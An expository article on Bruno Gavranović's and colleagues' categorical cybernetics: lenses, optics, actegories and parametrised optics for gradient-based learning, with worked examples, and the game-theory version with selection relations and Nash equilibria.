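# Bruno Gavranović's work on categorical cybernetics, optics and actegories

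## What is categorical cybernetics, and what are lenses and optics?

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied category theory, which applies a very abstract part of mathematics to problems in other fields. It studies systems that exchange information with their surroundings in both directions while something controls them. The simplest example is a layer of a neural network. The layer receives numbers from the previous layer and passes numbers to the next. An error signal later travels back along the same route, and a training algorithm uses it to adjust the layer's weights.

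The general framework comes from *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), by Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović, Jules Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel, all then at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. They proposed a single description for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and with a "controller". In machine learning the controller is an optimiser such as gradient descent; in game theory it is a collection of players choosing their moves. In conference slides with the same title, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) said they wanted processes that depend on an external parameter and send responses back to both the environment and whoever controls the parameter. Researchers in dynamical systems already had tools for the exchange with the environment. The 2021 framework gives a general treatment of the exchange with the controller, which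 a few earlier papers had hinted at.

In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, Hedges defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems, and concedes that academics have shunned the term since the field over-claimed in the 1960s and 1970s and collapsed. Category theory offers such a field compositionality, which means that a description of a large system follows from descriptions of its parts and of how they connect.

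### Origins and authorship

The programme grew out of compositional game theory and compositional accounts of machine learning. For games, Capucci's slides on cybernetic systems cite *Compositional Game Theory* by Ghani, Hedges, Winschel and Zahn (preprint 2016, published 2018), which introduced open games, fragments of games that can be joined together. For learning, the slides cite a 2019 paper by Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras that takes a similar approach to models trained by gradient descent. This training relies on backpropagation, the algorithm that carries error signals backward through a network. Payoffs in a game also flow backward, from outcomes to the decisions that led to them. Hedges describes this similarity between backpropagation and other processes as a key technical idea of the field.

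Hedges coined the name in 2019, according to Capucci's *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023). Hedges moved to Glasgow the following year, and Capucci arrived at the same time to start a doctorate. Gavranović was already there, having joined Strathclyde's Mathematically Structured Programming group in 2019 as a doctoral student of Neil Ghani, and was working on categorical machine learning. By 2020 the group therefore included people from both categorical cybernetics and categorical machine learning.

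The first paper with "categorical cybernetics" in its title was *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2020), which Toby St Clere Smithe, a theoretical neuroscientist at Oxford, presented at the Applied Category Theory conference on 7 July 2020. The written version, Smithe (2021), defines a cybernetic system as an open game together with a dynamical system that realises it, subject to a coherence condition. His main examples are models of the brain that predict their sensory input and act on the prediction. The Strathclyde authors instead put the controller's port into the basic notion of a process, but Smithe thanks Gavranović, Hedges and Ghani for conversations, and credits Hedges with finding the correct form of a map on which his main result depends.

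Individual credit within the Strathclyde group is harder to assign. In April 2021, a few weeks before the joint paper appeared, Capucci (2021) told the group in *Games with players* that most of the ideas were "the brainchild of a whole group of people" and that he had only packaged them.

Gavranović's papers follow both lines of work. According to *Bruno Gavranovic CV* (2022), he wrote *Learning Functors Using Gradient Descent* (2019) alone and *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2020) with Robert Atkey, Neil Ghani, Clemens Kupke, Jérémy Ledent and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, with Geoffrey Cruttwell, Ghani, Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi, was a preprint in 2021 and a conference paper in 2022. The cybernetics paper went to Applied Category Theory 2021, whose proceedings came out in 2022, according to the *Matteo Capucci* entry on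 nLab, a wiki for category theorists. Two more preprints date from 2021: a survey of category theory in machine learning, with Dan Shiebler and Wilson, and *Fibre Optics*, with Dylan Braithwaite, Capucci, Hedges and Rischel.

In 2022 he and Capucci wrote *Actegories for the Working Amthematician*, a reference work that began as an attempt to settle a question left over from the cybernetics paper. *Space-time tradeoffs of lenses and optics via higher category theory*, again by Gavranović alone, appeared in September 2022. His doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), brings together much of this work.

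Hedges co-founded the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (CyberCat Institute), a nonprofit for research and open-source software. It now advertises "Governance and control for the age of AI" and describes its mission as developing theory and software for governing systems that learn and make decisions.

### Categories, functors and monoidal categories

A category consists of objects and morphisms between them. Here, an object is a type of data, and a morphism f: X → Y is a process that turns data of type X into data of type Y. If the output type of f matches the input type of g, they compose to form f ; g, which means "f, then g". Composition must be associative, so that (f ; g) ; h = f ; (g ; h), and every object must have an identity morphism, which changes nothing. Sets and functions form a category called **Set**. The spaces ℝⁿ and the smooth functions between them form a category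 called **Smooth**, which is the usual setting for neural networks.

A functor F is a translation from one category to another. It sends objects to objects, processes to processes and identities to identities, and it satisfies F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g). This equation means that translating the parts of a system and then connecting them gives the same result as connecting the parts and then translating the whole.

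Sequence alone is not enough to draw a wiring diagram, because components also sit side by side. A monoidal category adds a product ⊗ that places objects and processes in parallel, and a unit object I that stands for "no data". Given f: A → B and g: B → C on one track, and h: D → E and i: E → F on another, the product must satisfy the interchange law

(f ⊗ h) ; (g ⊗ i) = (f ; g) ⊗ (h ; i).

Pairing up the stages and then running them in order gives the same result as assembling each track and then setting the tracks side by side. The other laws hold only up to isomorphism. X ⊗ I is a relabelled copy of X, and (X ⊗ Y) ⊗ Z is a relabelled copy of X ⊗ (Y ⊗ Z).

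One category can carry several such products. Gavranović points out in his thesis that on **Set**, with the cartesian product ×, a process X × Y → Z consumes an X and a Y, while with the disjoint union ⊔, a process X ⊔ Y → Z consumes an X or a Y. A product is cartesian when every process respects copying and deleting of data. Functions respect both, but random processes don't generally respect copying, since rolling one die and copying the result differs from rolling two dice. Whether the product is cartesian determines whether lenses suffice or optics are needed.

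### Actegories

Categorical cybernetics describes steering with an older algebraic idea, the action of one structure on another. For example, numbers act on vectors by scaling them, and scaling by 3 and then by 2 is the same as scaling by 6. In general, a monoid (a set with an associative multiplication and a neutral element 1) acts on a set C when each element m of the monoid turns each element c of C into an element m • c of C, with n • (m • c) = (n · m) • c and 1 • c = c.

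An actegory is the same thing one level up, with categories in place of sets. It consists of a monoidal category **M**, a category **C**, and a functor • : **M** × **C** → **C**, so that an object M of **M** and an object X of **C** give an object M • X of **C**. Isomorphisms take the place of the two equations:

I • X ≅ X and (M ⊗ N) • X ≅ M • (N • X).

Further equations, called coherence laws, ensure that different ways of combining these isomorphisms agree. The name "actegory" combines "action" and "category". In their 2022 paper, Capucci and Gavranović trace the concept to Jean Bénabou in 1967 and the name to an Australian seminar at the end of the twentieth century.

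The simplest useful example is **Set** acting on itself by the cartesian product, with M • X = M × X. The unit is a one-element set, the first isomorphism drops ∗ from the pair (∗, x), and the second rebrackets ((m, n), x) as (m, (n, x)). If X is the set of inputs to a machine and M is the set of positions of a dial on it, then M • X is the set of all pairs of a dial position and an input.

In this example the dial and the input are both sets, so a monoidal category would be enough. Actegories are useful when parameters and inputs are different kinds of thing. With an actegory, a modeller can restrict the parameters to a smaller category, or draw them from a category that does not contain the inputs at all.

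### Lenses

A lens is a process with a forward and a backward half. Each end of it has a pair of types, one for data going forward and one for feedback coming back. A lens from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) consists of

- a forward map f: X → Y, and
- a backward map f♯: X × Y′ → X′.

The forward map turns an input x into an output y. The environment takes y and returns feedback y′. The backward map combines y′ with x to produce feedback x′ for whatever supplied x.

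Lenses began as a way to update data, as Hedges recalls in the abstract of the 2023 Bayes Centre talk *Introduction to categorical cybernetics*. For example, let X be a set of customer records and Y the set of postcodes, with X′ = X and Y′ = Y. The forward map reads the postcode off a record. The backward map takes the old record x and a new postcode and returns the corrected record. It needs x because the postcode alone does not determine the customer's name.

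Now take a second lens from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′), with forward map g and backward map g♯. The composite lens has the maps

- forward: x ↦ g(f(x)), and
- backward: (x, z′) ↦ f♯(x, g♯(f(x), z′)).

The types allow only this backward formula. Only f♯ produces an x′, and it takes an x, which is given, and a y′. Only g♯ produces a y′, and it takes the z′ supplied by the environment and a y. The only source of a y is f(x).

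A small calculation shows the rule at work. Let f(x) = x² and g(y) = 3y, and let each backward map multiply the incoming feedback by the derivative of the forward map. This gives f♯(x, y′) = 2x · y′ and g♯(y, z′) = 3 · z′. Start with x = 2:

- Forward, f gives 4 and g then gives 12.
- Backward, with feedback 1 at the far end, g♯(4, 1) = 3, and then f♯(2, 3) = 2 · 2 · 3 = 12.

The composite function is 3x², its derivative is 6x, and at x = 2 that is 12. Lens composition has reproduced the chain rule. (The two 12s are a coincidence. At x = 3 the forward value is 27 and the feedback is 18.)

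The calculation works for any smooth functions, with the transposed matrix of partial derivatives replacing the single derivative. This gives a functor from **Smooth** to the category of lenses that pairs each function with its backward pass. The chain rule is exactly the statement that this assignment respects composition, and Cruttwell, Gavranović and their co-authors built their account of gradient-based learning on it. A programmer who knows the backward map of each component can use the composition rule to get the backward map of the whole network.

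Smithe's central result in *Cyber Kittens* is that Bayesian updates compose in the same way as derivatives. Suppose a random process c turns a hidden cause into an intermediate state, and a second process, d, turns that state into an observation. For each process, Bayes' rule turns an output into a revised belief about the input, but it requires a prior belief about that input. Smithe proved that one can update in two steps. The first step revises the belief about the intermediate state, using the prior obtained by applying c to the belief about the cause. The second step uses the result to revise the belief about the cause. Up to events of probability zero, this agrees with a single update through both processes at once. The prior used in the first step has the same role as f(x) in the lens formula.

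### Optics

Every lens carries its whole input x over from the forward half to the backward half. An optic leaves the choice of what to carry to the person who builds it. Let **M** act on **C** and on **D**, where **C** holds the forward processes and **D** the backward ones. An optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) is a triple (M, v, u) made of

- an object M of **M**, the residual,
- a forward process v: X → M • Y in **C**, and
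- a backward process u: M • Y′ → X′ in **D**.

When the action is the product of sets, v outputs a pair (m, y). The value y goes to the environment, and m stays inside as memory until the feedback y′ arrives. Then u combines m and y′ to produce x′. An observer at the ports sees x, y, y′ and x′, but not m.

Different memories can therefore produce the same behaviour, and the definition treats such optics as equal. Take the squaring example again. One optic stores the input, with v(x) = (x, x²) and u(m, y′) = 2m · y′. Another does the doubling early and stores the derivative, with v(x) = (2x, x²) and u(m, y′) = m · y′. They differ only in where the map m ↦ 2m takes place: after the store in one case, before it in the other. The general rule, for any map r: M → N between residuals, any v: X → M • Y and any u: N • Y′ → X′, is

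(M, v, (r • Y′) ; u) ~ (N, v ; (r • Y), u).

A map that acts only on the residual can be moved between the forward half and the backward half without changing the optic. Strictly speaking, an optic is therefore an equivalence class of triples related by such moves. Triples in the same class count as equal even though they can differ in memory use and running time, a difference Gavranović examined in 2022.

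Composition also shows why the definition uses actegories. When a second optic (N, w, t) from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′) follows (M, v, u), running v and then w gives a process X → M • (N • Z). The second actegory isomorphism turns the target into (M ⊗ N) • Z. In the backward direction, t takes N and the feedback z′ and returns y′, then u takes M and y′. The composite is therefore an optic with residual M ⊗ N, which holds both memories. Without the isomorphism, the nested memories would not combine into one residual, and the composite would not have the form of an optic.

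Optics reduce to lenses when **M**, **C** and **D** are all the same cartesian category, acting on itself by its product. In such a category, a process v: X → M × Y amounts to a pair of separate processes, k: X → M for the memory and f: X → Y for the output. So v is the same as copying x, then applying f to one copy and k to the other. Since k acts only on what will be stored, we can use the sliding rule to move it to the backward half. The stored value is then x itself, and the backward half becomes a map X × Y′ → X′, which together with f forms a lens.

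The argument fails when copying fails. If v is a random process, its two outputs can be correlated. For example, the memory may record something about the coin toss that determined the output. No pair of separate random processes X → M and X → Y reproduces that correlation, so k cannot slide away, and the optic can express something that no lens of the kind above can. Other actions give other behaviour. With the disjoint union of sets as the action, v: X → M ⊔ Y either outputs a y or keeps an m instead, so the process branches. Capucci and colleagues mention these optics, called prisms, as a way to model control flow.

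## How does a parametrised optic describe a learning system?

An optic has ports for data and feedback at both ends, but none for a controller such as a training algorithm. Capucci and colleagues add this port with a construction called **Para**, which works on any actegory, including one made of optics.

### The Para construction

Let **M** act on **C**. A process from X to Y in **Para**(**C**) consists of an object M of **M**, called the parameter, and a process φ: M • X → Y in **C**. For example, a very small neural network layer multiplies its input by a weight. Here X, Y and M are all the real line, and φ(w, x) = wx.

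If a second process ψ: N • Y → Z follows φ, the composite collects both parameters:

(N ⊗ M) • X ≅ N • (M • X) → N • Y → Z.

The isomorphism regroups the parameters, the first arrow applies φ and leaves N unchanged, and the second arrow applies ψ. Two layers with weights w₁ and w₂ therefore compose into one process with parameter (w₂, w₁), in which each weight still belongs to its own layer.

A modeller can also change the parameter without changing the rest of the process, which is called reparametrisation. Any map r: M′ → M turns φ into a process with parameter M′, namely (r • X) ; φ. For example, r(t) = eᵗ keeps the weight of the small layer positive. The controller sets t, which can be any number, and the layer multiplies by eᵗ.

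**Para**(**C**) includes these changes of parameter as 2-cells, which are morphisms between morphisms. It is a bicategory, so composition of morphisms may be associative only up to an invertible 2-cell.

### Optics with a parameter port

A controller needs feedback as well as influence, so the parameter of an optic is a pair (P, Q), with P going in and Q coming out. It acts on a pair (X, X′) to give (P • X, Q • X′). A parametrised optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) then consists of P, Q, a residual M and two processes:

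- forward, v: P • X → M • Y, and
- backward, u: M • Y′ → Q • X′.

The sliding rule for residuals applies as before. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, the ports have these roles:

| Port | What it carries | What connects to it |
|---|---|---|
| X | input | training data, or the previous layer |
| Y | output | loss function, or the next layer |
| Y′ | gradient for the output | loss function, or the next layer |
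| X′ | gradient for the input | the previous layer |
| P | weights | optimiser |
| Q | gradient for the weights | optimiser |
| M | values stored for the backward pass | nothing outside the optic |

In their conference slides, Capucci and colleagues centrally claim that parametrised optics are the right setting for "cybernetic" processes. To support this, they relabel the same diagram for game theory, variational inference (a way to approximate Bayesian updates) and reinforcement learning. The paper works out only neural networks and games.

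Whoever describes the system chooses to treat w as the weight and x as the data, since the function wx does not determine this. Capucci and colleagues likewise argue that, in control generally, whether something counts as an agent depends on how the modeller describes the system, because every process in **Para**(**C**) is already a process in **C** with its inputs arranged differently. The framework therefore offers no test for whether a given system contains an agent.

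### One training step

Two of the small layers in sequence compute h = w₁x and ŷ = w₂h. In the backward pass, a single layer with weight w and input x receives a gradient y′ for its output. It returns x · y′ as the gradient for the weight and w · y′ as the gradient for the input, so it has to store both w and x.

Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The target is 10 and the loss is ½(ŷ − 10)². Forward, the first layer outputs h = 2 and the second outputs ŷ = 6, which gives a loss of 8. The derivative of the loss at that point is 6 − 10 = −4, and this is the error signal that enters the second layer from the right. Backward:

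- The second layer returns 2 · (−4) = −8 for w₂ and 3 · (−4) = −12 for h.
- The first layer receives −12 and returns 1 · (−12) = −12 for w₁ and 2 · (−12) = −24 for x.

Each layer used only its own stored values and the signal from its neighbour. The composition rules for **Para** and optics sent the two weight gradients to the parameter port of the whole network.

Those gradients are not yet new weights. Gradient descent produces the new weights by subtracting a small multiple of each gradient from the current weight, and this rule is itself a lens. With a step size of 0.01 it has the maps

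- forward: p ↦ p, and
- backward: (p, p′) ↦ p − 0.01 · p′.

The update rule's forward map passes the current weight to the network. Its backward map uses both that weight and the gradient, which is why the rule is a lens rather than a plain function. Attaching the rule to the network's parameter port is a reparametrisation. The port then takes in a weight and returns a new weight, whereas the port of the network alone returns a gradient.

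In the example the new weights are w₂ = 3 + 0.08 = 3.08 and w₁ = 2 + 0.12 = 2.12. The output rises to about 6.53 and the loss falls from 8 to about 6.02.

### Weight tying and adversarial networks

Engineers often make two parts of a network share one weight, a technique called weight tying. In **Para** this is a reparametrisation along the copy map w ↦ (w, w). The backward half of copying is addition, so the shared weight receives the sum of the gradients from the two parts.

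Suppose both layers above share the weight 2. The output is then 4 and the error signal is −6. Each layer returns a weight gradient of −12, and the two sum to −24. This matches the derivative of ½(w² − 10)², which is 2w(w² − 10), or −24 at w = 2.

Capucci and colleagues use weight tying to describe a generative adversarial network (GAN), and call their account the first categorical formalisation of GANs. A GAN consists of two networks with opposed goals. The generator turns random numbers into fake samples, such as images. The discriminator gives each sample a score, which should be low for samples that look real. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for fake samples and once for real ones, and the copy map gives both appearances the same weights. Gradient descent is attached to the generator's parameter port and gradient ascent to the discriminator's. Neither network's outward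 behaviour changes during a step, and both use the same training signal, but they move their weights in opposite directions.

Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, write out the update in full. They give the fake sample the label 1 and the real sample the label −1, so that the quantity in dispute is the cost of the fake minus the cost of the real one. A toy version has a generator pz and a discriminator that assigns a sample s the cost qs. Let z = 1, p = 2 and q = −1, let the real sample be 5, and let the step size be 0.1:

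- The fake sample is 2. The costs are −2 for the fake and −5 for the real sample, a difference of 3.
- The gradient for p is −1. Descent moves p to 2.1, and the fake sample moves towards the real one.
- The two copies of the discriminator contribute 2 and −5 to the gradient for q, which sum to −3. Ascent moves q to −1.3, and the difference in cost between the original two samples grows to 3.9.

As long as the fake sample stays below the real one, q keeps falling, and nothing in the toy example limits it. The Wasserstein GAN, which both papers take as their model, restricts how steep the discriminator can be. Capucci and colleagues leave that condition out for simplicity.

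### Other optimisers, other categories and an implementation

*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) gives the detailed theory of the learning case. It starts from any category in which each map f has a reverse derivative R[f], an operation that obeys seven axioms modelled on calculus. The functor that pairs each map with its reverse derivative extends to parametrised maps, so it turns a forward network into a parametrised lens that includes the backward pass. In the 2024 version, Cruttwell and colleagues show that the update step needs only the first five axioms, as the other two concern higher derivatives.

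The loss and the learning rate are also components of the diagram. The loss is a process whose parameter is the correct answer. The learning rate is a lens that closes off the right-hand end and sends back a constant, such as −0.01, in response to the loss. In the two-layer example, the error signal entering the network is then 0.04 instead of −4, the weight signals are 0.08 and 0.12, and the update lens adds them. The new weights are again 3.08 and 2.12, because the backward pass is linear in the feedback. (The formula that Cruttwell and colleagues print for the derivative of the squared error lists its two components in the wrong order, but their update rule uses the right one.)

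This arrangement removes a restriction in the earlier paper by Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, which used a single functor to add the backward pass, the loss and gradient descent together. That functor worked only if a partial derivative of the loss was invertible, which machine learning practice does not require. Cruttwell and colleagues avoid this condition by adding the loss through composition and the optimiser through reparametrisation.

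Optimisers with memory are also lenses, which carry a state alongside the weights. Momentum, Adagrad and Adam, three common training algorithms, all have this form, and their forward maps pass the weights on unchanged. The forward map of Nesterov momentum gives the network p + γs instead of the weights p, where s records earlier changes and γ is a fixed number. The network then computes its gradient at a point other than its current weights. Lens composition handles this lookahead without the special code that programmers usually write for it.

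Attaching the optimiser to the input port instead of the parameter port keeps the function the same but changes the input rather than the weights. In the two-layer example, training discards the gradient of −24 for x. A gradient-descent step on x uses that gradient to move x from 1 to 1.24, which raises the output from 6 to 7.44 with both weights fixed. Deep dreaming uses the same method to alter a picture step by step so that a trained classifier gives it a higher score for a chosen label, such as "cat".

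The theory also covers Boolean circuits, where every value is 0 or 1 and addition is exclusive or. For example, a circuit might multiply its input a by a parameter p. If p = 0, a = 1 and the correct output is 1, the circuit outputs 0 and the error is 1. The signal for p is a · 1 = 1, and adding it flips p to 1, which corrects the output. Flipping a bit is the only possible change, so ascent and descent coincide, and Cruttwell and colleagues therefore cannot model GANs in this setting.

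Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a Python library in which a lens is a pair of functions and users build networks by composing lenses. They implemented the same models in it and in Keras, a mainstream deep learning library, and report comparable accuracy, including on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This is evidence that the construction computes the right gradients, though the paper gives no accuracy figures or running times.

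*Autodiff through function types* (2026), a CyberCat Institute post reporting joint work with Gavranović, extends this approach to programs that take or return functions. It derives the backward pass for such programs from a property of additive lenses, whose backward maps respect addition of feedback. The method was already known and, according to the post, the idea does not revolutionise machine learning, although it sounds as if it should.

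### Storing or recomputing

In a category with copying, lenses and optics describe the same behaviour, but a computer does different work to run them. Composing the two layers as optics keeps both residuals, so the value h = 2 is still in memory when the feedback arrives. The composite lens can carry only its own input, x and the two weights, so its backward pass has to compute h again.

Gavranović (2022), in *Optics vs Lenses, Operationally*, argued that this always makes a composite lens less efficient than the matching optic. He qualified this claim in a longer paper that September, describing a trade-off in which lenses use less memory than optics but take more time. Engineers who train very large networks already make this trade-off with gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. Conal Elliott had noticed the duplicated work in 2018, and Gavranović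 added the link to checkpointing.

How much a lens recomputes depends on the order of assembly. By the composition rule, the backward pass of "A, then B" first reruns the forward map of A to recover the input of B. For four lenses with forward maps f₁ to f₄, the two extreme bracketings give:

- L₁ ; (L₂ ; (L₃ ; L₄)) reruns f₁, then f₂, then f₃, which makes 3 repeated evaluations.
- ((L₁ ; L₂) ; L₃) ; L₄ reruns f₁, f₂ and f₃ to reach L₄, then f₁ and f₂ to reach L₃, then f₁ to reach L₂, which makes 6.

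Composing n lenses repeats n − 1 forward computations under the first bracketing and n(n − 1)/2 under the second, while composing optics repeats none. Both bracketings return the same answer because composition is associative, but they may use different amounts of time and memory. Gavranović's estimate of constant memory and quadratic time fits the second bracketing, which rebuilds each value from the original input and then discards it. The first accumulates all the intermediate values during the backward pass, so it saves memory only before the feedback arrives.

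The usual definition of optics cannot express any of this because it treats optics that differ by a sliding move as equal. Gavranović distinguishes them in a 2-category called **2-Optic**. Its morphisms are the triples (M, v, u) themselves, and its 2-cells are the maps between residuals that justify a sliding move. He reads a 2-cell as "can be optimised to".

For two lenses with forward maps f: A → B and g: B → C, composing them and then converting the result to an optic gives the residual A, while converting each lens first and then composing gives A × B. The 2-cell from the first optic to the second is the map a ↦ (a, f(a)), which computes the intermediate value once and stores it. The embedding of lenses into optics therefore preserves composition only up to a 2-cell with a fixed direction, which makes it an oplax functor rather than an ordinary one. Treating all optics connected by 2-cells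 as equal recovers the ordinary category of optics.

A 2-cell records that a rewrite exists, but not how much time or memory it uses, and whether the rewrite is an improvement depends on how much memory is available. Part of the mathematics is also unfinished. Gavranović proved that for each fixed pair of ends, the conversions between lenses and optics form an adjunction, which is weaker than the original equivalence. He conjectured that these adjunctions come from a single adjunction between the whole structures as double categories, which have two kinds of morphism, but he left the proof to future work.

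### Closing the loop

With gradient descent attached, the two-layer network takes the weights 2 and 3 and returns 2.12 and 3.08, but nothing in the diagram carries the new weights back to the start. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that parametrised optics contain no feedback mechanism, although feedback is central to cybernetics. Each application has to supply its own feedback. Learning systems repeat an update, while game theorists look directly for an equilibrium.

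Cruttwell and colleagues had sketched a way to describe repeated training steps. One step uses a training example to turn old weights into new ones, so it is a process in **Para** from the space of weights P to itself, with the example as its parameter. Composing it with itself gives two steps, with two examples as the parameter. Further composition gives a path through the space of weights that depends on the dataset. This describes any finite number of steps, but it leaves no ports for connecting the training system to anything else.

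In a later post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges defines iteration data for any port (X, X′) as a memory M, an initial state I → M ⊗ X, and an iterator M ⊗ X′ → M ⊗ X that turns the memory and the latest feedback into the next memory and the next value. In the example, X and X′ are both the space of weights, the initial state is the pair (2, 3), and the iterator uses no extra memory and returns the new weights unchanged. Iterating on the same training example gives the pairs (2, 3), (2.12, 3.08), (2.23, 3.15) and so on, with losses of 8, 6.02 and 4.43.

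The diagram can also be cut on the other side of the gradient-descent lens. The feedback is then a gradient, and the iterator must store the current weights so it can subtract the gradient from them. Hedges's definition covers both cuts and treats them as equivalent. He adds that in a cartesian category one can drop M and keep only an initial value and a map X′ → X, but the second cut is a counterexample, because the next weights can't be computed from the latest gradient alone.

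To make such loops composable, Hedges again uses **Para**, but attaches iteration data to every parameter. He credits this variant to Gavranović's thesis. A process is then an optic with a hidden state port, the data for iterating it, and ordinary ports that can connect to other systems. Treating the different cuts as the same requires treating all processes connected by 2-cells as equal, a step that **2-Optic** avoids. Hedges conjectures that the construction applies well beyond iteration, as a general way to add new initial states to a symmetric monoidal category (one where parallel components can swap places), but leaves the proof to others.

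## How does the same framework describe players and equilibria?

Gradient descent needs only one feedback value for each weight, such as the −12 for w₁ in the two-layer network, but a player in a game needs a function that gives the payoff of every available move while the other player's move stays fixed. Suppose a player cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma and receives a payoff of 3. To judge whether that was a good choice, the player also needs to know the payoff for defecting against the same move.

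*From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) made this comparison exact by constructing a functor that turns each learner of the kind studied by Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras into a game, with roughly one player for each parameter. A learner updates its parameters in response to a single value y, whereas players respond to a function k: Y → R, which also covers moves that nobody made. Hedges suggested that these counterfactuals are the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory. He also programmed a market with two competing firms and replaced each firm's exact optimisation with one step of gradient descent. Repeating these steps led quickly to the market equilibrium.

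### Selection relations

Capucci and colleagues describe an agent's goals with a selection relation

ε ⊆ X × (X → R).

X is the set of choices and R is the set of outcomes. A function k: X → R gives the outcome that each choice would lead to, and the pair (x, k) belongs to ε when the agent accepts the choice x in the situation k. The standard example is argmax, which describes a player who maximises a number. It contains (x, k) exactly when k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X. If cooperating (C) would give the player 3 and defecting (D) would give 5, the player accepts only D. If both would give 5, the player accepts either.

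Choices and outcome functions are both special cases of lenses. Let I = (1, 1), where 1 is a set with one element. A lens from I to (X, R) is called a state. Its backward map is trivial because its target is 1, so a state is just a choice x in X, given by the forward map. A lens from (X, R) to I is called a costate. Its forward map is trivial for the same reason, so a costate is just an outcome function k: X → R, given by the backward map X × 1 → R. A selection relation is therefore a relation between the states and costates of (X, R).

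With this reformulation, a lens can change both what an agent chooses and what it cares about. Given a lens f from (X, R) to (Y, S), the transported relation accepts a state of (Y, S) in the situation k if that state equals x ; f for some x that ε accepts in the situation f ; k. The forward half of f translates the choices, and the backward half translates the outcomes.

### The Nash product

Now let two agents have selection relations ε on (X, R) and δ on (Y, S). They face a joint outcome function k, which sends each pair of choices to an outcome for each agent. Fixing y and ignoring the second agent's outcome gives a function k_y: X → R. Fixing x and ignoring the first agent's outcome gives k_x: Y → S. The Nash product combines the two relations:

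ε ⊠ δ = {(x ⊗ y, k) : (x, k_y) ∈ ε and (y, k_x) ∈ δ}.

Each agent judges its own choice with the other agent's choice held fixed. Two maximisers therefore accept the pairs of choices from which neither gains by deviating alone, which are the Nash equilibria. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, writes this as "Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax" and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a derived concept, not a primitive one.

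The definition allows only states of the form x ⊗ y, in which the two choices are independent. Over sets this excludes nothing, because every element of X × Y is a pair. With random processes, it excludes correlated choices. For example, two players might watch the same coin and both cooperate on heads and defect on tails. No pair of independent random choices reproduces that pattern, so the Nash product excludes it whatever the payoffs are. Capucci and colleagues chose this restriction because the Nash product models players who decide without communicating.

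### Building a game

A game in the 2021 paper consists of a parametrised lens and a selection relation on its parameter port (Ω, ℧). Elements of Ω are strategy profiles, which contain a strategy for each player, and elements of ℧ are the rewards that the players care about. Over sets, a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) with this port consists of three functions:

- The play function P: Ω × X → Y turns the strategies and a starting state into moves.
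- The coplay function C: Ω × X × R → S sends payoff information back to earlier stages.
- The intrinsic utility function U: Ω × X × R → ℧ computes the rewards.

To analyse the game, fix a starting state h and a payoff function k: Y → R. Together they close the open ports and leave a single function,

K(ω) = U(ω, h, k(P(ω, h))),

which gives the reward that each strategy profile would bring. The equilibria are the profiles ω for which (ω, K) ∈ ε.

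In a single decision, a player observes x, chooses y and receives a real number. A strategy is a function from X to Y. The play function applies the strategy, the intrinsic utility function returns the payoff, and coplay does nothing. The player's preference for a high payoff over a low one comes only from argmax, not from this lens.

### Comparison with earlier open games

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) puts preferences inside the game itself. An open game has strategies, a play function, a coplay function and a best-response relation that depends on the history h and the continuation k. The definition of a basic decision already contains argmax.

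*Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (Atkey, Kupke and colleagues, 2021), which Gavranović co-wrote, instead uses a predicate that picks out the equilibrium strategies for each h and k. Every new variant of open games, such as games with random strategies, had needed a fresh proof that its games compose in sequence and in parallel. To deal with this, Atkey and colleagues build the definition in steps: they start from lenses or optics, attach a predicate, and then index the result by strategies. They prove that each step preserves both kinds of composition. In a sequence of two games, they test the first game against a future that includes the second, and the second against the state that the first produces. The composite is in equilibrium when both tests succeed. The same method gives the learners of Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras if one leaves out the predicate and uses **Para** to supply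 the parameters.

Every game of the 2021 kind determines an open game with the same strategies, play and coplay, whose predicate accepts ω when (ω, K) ∈ ε. Capucci and colleagues state that this translation is a functor, so it respects composition, but it does not work in reverse. An open game does not record rewards, so a player who maximises r and a player who minimises −r produce the same open game. Some predicates also do not come from any selection relation. For example, suppose a game has only one strategy, which plays C, and its predicate depends on the payoff of D. No selection relation can produce this predicate, because K evaluates k only at moves that some strategy plays and so contains no information about k(D).

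The authors nevertheless count the narrower definition as an improvement, because it separates decisions from the agents who make them. Hedges had described the underlying difficulty in *Morphisms of open games* (2017), which notes that game theorists usually describe a game first and then choose among several notions of solution, whereas an open game has Nash equilibrium built in. Separating decisions from agents also solves a technical problem that arises when one agent makes several decisions. If every decision comes with its own maximiser, nothing records that two decisions belong to the same agent.

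### The Prisoner's Dilemma with two players and with one

Capucci and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show the difference. They leave the payoffs unspecified, but the following values are typical, with the first player's payoff listed first:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two decisions in parallel form a lens with parameter port ({C, D}², ℝ²). Attaching the payoff table as a costate closes the lens, and the function K is then the table itself. With two separate players, the selection relation is argmax ⊠ argmax:

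- At (C, C), either player would gain 2 by switching to D.
- At (C, D) and (D, C), the player who cooperates would gain 1 by switching.
- At (D, D), either player would lose 1 by switching.

The only equilibrium is (D, D).

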